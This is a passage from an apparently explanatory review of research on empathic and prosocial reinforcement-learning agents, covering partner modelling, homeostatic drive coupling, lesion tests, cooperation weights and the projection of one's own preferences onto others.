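In one test, two agents collect coins of three colours. Each agent is assigned a colour that the other doesn't know. Both receive the same reward, which is the sum of the squares of the numbers of coins collected in their two colours, minus the square of the number collected in the third. Four coins in each agent's colour earn 32 points. If two of the four coins in the partner's colour are replaced by coins in the third colour, the total falls to 16.

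SOM agents collected significantly more coins in their partner's colour than in the third colour. Agents trained without SOM, including two kinds that could predict the partner's next move about half the time, collected equal numbers of both. In a competitive game, SOM agents won about 75–80% of matches against these other agents. Across three games, the SOM agents' final estimate of the other player's goal was right about 60–80% of the time.

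SOM did only slightly better than the alternatives in a game where one agent had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the other. An agent can use its own policy to interpret a partner walking to a door only once it has learned to do that itself, so each agent had to learn both roles first. The goals also came from lists of three to five options. Raileanu and colleagues left partners who differ from the agent, and partners it first meets after training, to later work.

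### Agents that keep themselves alive

SOM agents receive their goals and rewards from the game. A *homeostatic agent* gets its reward from its own condition. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and energy within a range it can survive. The agent has an internal quantity with a *set point*, and its *drive* $D$ measures how far it is from that point. Its reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

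$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1}).$$

Suppose the set point is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, and $\beta$ is 100. A meal that raises energy from −0.3 to −0.2 earns $100 \times (0.09 - 0.04) = 5$ points. The same meal at an energy of 0.1 loses 3 points, because the agent has already had enough. Over an endless run, the discounted rewards add up to

$$\beta\left[D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{t+1}\right],$$

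so the agent does best by keeping its future drive low.

### Sharing food

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested when such an agent would feed another agent. They took the idea from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food, and its partner can't reach any. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. At every step the possessor either eats, which sets its own energy to high, or passes the food, which sets its partner's energy to high. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

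The drive is 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy. In two of the four conditions, Yoshida and Man *coupled* the agents by adding half the partner's drive to the possessor's:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}.$$

The following table gives the possessor's expected drive after one step if it starts high and the partner starts low.

| Action | Without coupling | With coupling |
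|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Pass | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Without coupling, eating is always better, because passing leaves the possessor with a 10% risk of dropping to low. The four conditions separate seeing the partner's energy from being affected by it:

| Condition | Sees the partner's energy | Coupled to the partner's drive | Passes food |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely |
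| Affective | No | Yes | Often, whether or not the partner needs it |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Selectively, when the partner is low |

Both agents lasted long only in the affective and full conditions. The affective possessor couldn't tell when its partner was hungry, so it passed more food than the partner needed. The full possessor passed food more often when its partner was hungry.

The pattern was the same in a corridor, where the possessor had to fetch food from one end and carry it to the other, and in an open field, where both agents could move. In the field, an agent whose energy fell too low couldn't move until the other brought it food. Uncoupled agents didn't learn to rescue each other, even though a rescued partner could have helped them later.

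Passing food can only lower the possessor's reward unless the agents are coupled, so a well-trained possessor could not have produced any other result in the first experiment. Because the reward is the fall in drive, coupling an agent by adding half its partner's drive to its own is the same as adding half the partner's reward. The simulator supplied the partner's true state, so the coupled helper was still trained on a reward that depended on its partner's.

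### Reading a partner's expression

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, removed the need for the partner's true state. They gave each agent an outward expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed neural network computes from its energy. The possessor can see the partner's expression but not its energy. It learns to read expressions by studying itself:

1. As it acts, it records its own energy $s$ and its own expression $v$.
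2. It trains a decoder to recover the energy from the expression, by reducing the average of $(\text{dec}(v) - s)^2$.
3. It applies the decoder to the partner's expression and treats the result as the partner's energy.
4. In the coupled conditions, it squares this estimate to get the partner's drive and adds half of it to its own.

This process never uses the partner's reward function. The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the corridor, averaged over 20 training runs, when the possessor used decoded expressions. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

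| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts 333 steps, so the cognitive possessor did about as well as a possessor that ignores its partner. In the full condition, learning to read expressions more than doubled survival. The benefit is less certain in the affective condition because the ranges overlap.

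It is odd that an untrained decoder worked at all. Its output still changes with the partner's energy, so feeding the partner may sometimes have lowered the estimated drive by chance. Yoshida and Man suspect that the continuous variation of energy matters here, but they leave the explanation open.

### Cutting the connection

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) rebuilt the experiment with an agent small enough to inspect completely. The agent simulates the possible action sequences and, without any learning, picks the one that leaves its own internal state in the best condition. Its distress is its shortfall from the set point, plus $\lambda$ times the partner's shortfall.

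In a one-step version, the agent switches from eating to passing once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.91. In a longer version, it has to collect food at one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to the partner at the other end. In both versions, the agent never helped when it had access to the partner's state without coupling. With coupling, it helped every time. In the corridor, helping raised the partner's final energy from 0.02 to 0.27 and lowered the agent's own from 0.745 to 0.605.

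Sanyal then ran *lesion tests*, which disable one part of a system to find out what it does. A sham lesion, which left the coupling intact, didn't affect helping. Helping stopped when Sanyal switched the coupling off, and also when Sanyal fed it a wrong value for the partner's energy. The wrong-value test is the most informative. It shows that the agent wasn't passing food merely because its calculations included an extra number.

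The finding that observation alone had no effect is less informative because, as Sanyal acknowledges, setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the only path by which the partner's state could affect the agent's choice. The simulation also has no randomness, so a help rate of 100% is one outcome, not a success rate over varied trials. Even with coupling, the agent didn't rescue its partner at any tested value of $\lambda$ up to 1 when energy ran down faster and food restored less.

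### Knowing a need and being moved by it

A helper has to find out what its partner needs and have a reason to act on it. The cognitive possessor lacks the reason, and the affective possessor lacks the knowledge. The language models that predicted their opponent at rock, paper, scissors and still played badly had both the knowledge and a reason to use it, but they didn't use their predictions to choose their moves.

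Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to separate understanding a partner from caring about its payoff. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent weights its own payoff by $1-\lambda$ and its partner's by $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at zero, learning an accurate model of the partner didn't lead to cooperation, but a sufficiently high $\lambda$ for both agents did.

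An agent that is concerned for its partner can be exploited if the partner is not concerned for it. In a single round against a partner who defects, cooperating is worth $5\lambda$ to the agent and defecting is worth 1, so an agent with $\lambda = 0.5$ cooperates and gets nothing itself. Albarracin and colleagues found that the more concerned agent was systematically exploited when the two agents' levels of concern differed greatly. A personal assistant might reasonably accept this imbalance with its own user, but not with a seller it is bargaining with on the user's behalf.

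### Partners with different needs

Coupling makes a helper care about the needs it attributes to its partner, which may differ from the partner's actual needs. Suppose the partner in the corridor has a set point of 0.5 instead of 0. At an energy of 0, its true drive is 0.25, and a meal would lower it to 0.16. The helper reads the partner's energy correctly but compares it with its own set point of 0, so it infers that the partner needs nothing and that a meal would leave it slightly worse off.

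The helper can also misread its partner's expressions. If the partner's expression at any energy level looks like the helper's own at a level 0.5 higher, the helper will try to keep its partner at −0.5, halfway to starvation. *Interpretation, Learning, and Empathy as One Constraint* (2026) gives the human example of two clinicians who both talk about "pain", although one learned the word mostly from injuries and the other from psychosomatic cases. Neither can notice the misunderstanding until it leads them to act differently.

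Yoshida and Man tested neither case. Their two agents have the same set point, and the same network produces their expressions. Sanyal's wrong-energy lesion comes closest, but it corrupts the signal rather than giving the partner a different body.

Language models can project their own interests onto others. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded negotiations over five issues and asked a model to name one negotiator's top priority. They also gave the model a private table of what each issue was worth to it. On the same transcripts, the model was right 66.6% of the time when its table matched the negotiator's and 51.6% when the two were opposed. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They tested only one model on this task, so others may project less.

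Projection does less harm when the need is nearly universal. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) had a simulated robot imagine swapping places with a cat and value the cat's position by the robot's own rewards. A collision harms only one of them, but harm is bad for either, and the robot learned to harm the cat less often. However, they point out that a robot may also be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall socket, which a cat would not enjoy.

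In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) tested five agents with different tastes, each of which judged the others' outcomes with a model of its own reward. They all ate apples, which stopped growing unless someone did the unrewarded work of cleaning a river. Two of the agents valued apples twice as much as the rest. With a dislike of inequality added to their rewards, the poorest agent earned 224 when agents used their own reward models and 117 when they saw one another's true rewards. But even agents that could see the difference in taste didn't act on it, so Mohamed and colleagues say the test can't show whether judging others by oneself is misleading. The difference was also mild, since all the agents wanted apples.

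A helper can instead translate the partner's situation into its own terms. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) compares this to someone who dislikes liquorice but understands another person's pleasure in it by imagining chocolate. In the paper, the helper collects pellets of one colour and its partner collects pellets of another. A network changes the partner's view of the game just enough that the helper, using its own value function, would choose the action the partner took. The network typically changes the partner's pellets to the helper's colour. In two games, only the helper could open a door for its partner, and it usually did so despite a small penalty to itself.

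This is direct evidence that a helper can use itself as a model for a partner who wants different things, at least in small games. But each of the partner's wants must have a counterpart in the helper's experience. The method also assumes that the partner likes its pellets about as much as the helper likes its own, which behaviour alone can't confirm.

Mohamed and colleagues suggest another repair, treating one's own reward as a first guess and correcting it by watching the partner. If the two-door helper likes room A and starts 80% sure that its partner does too, one step by the partner toward room B lowers that confidence to 50%, and three steps lower it to 6%. A few steps are therefore enough to correct a wrong guess about the room. But if a patient helper wrongly assumes that its partner is patient too, no number of steps will correct the mistake, because a partner in a hurry walks the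 same way as a patient one.
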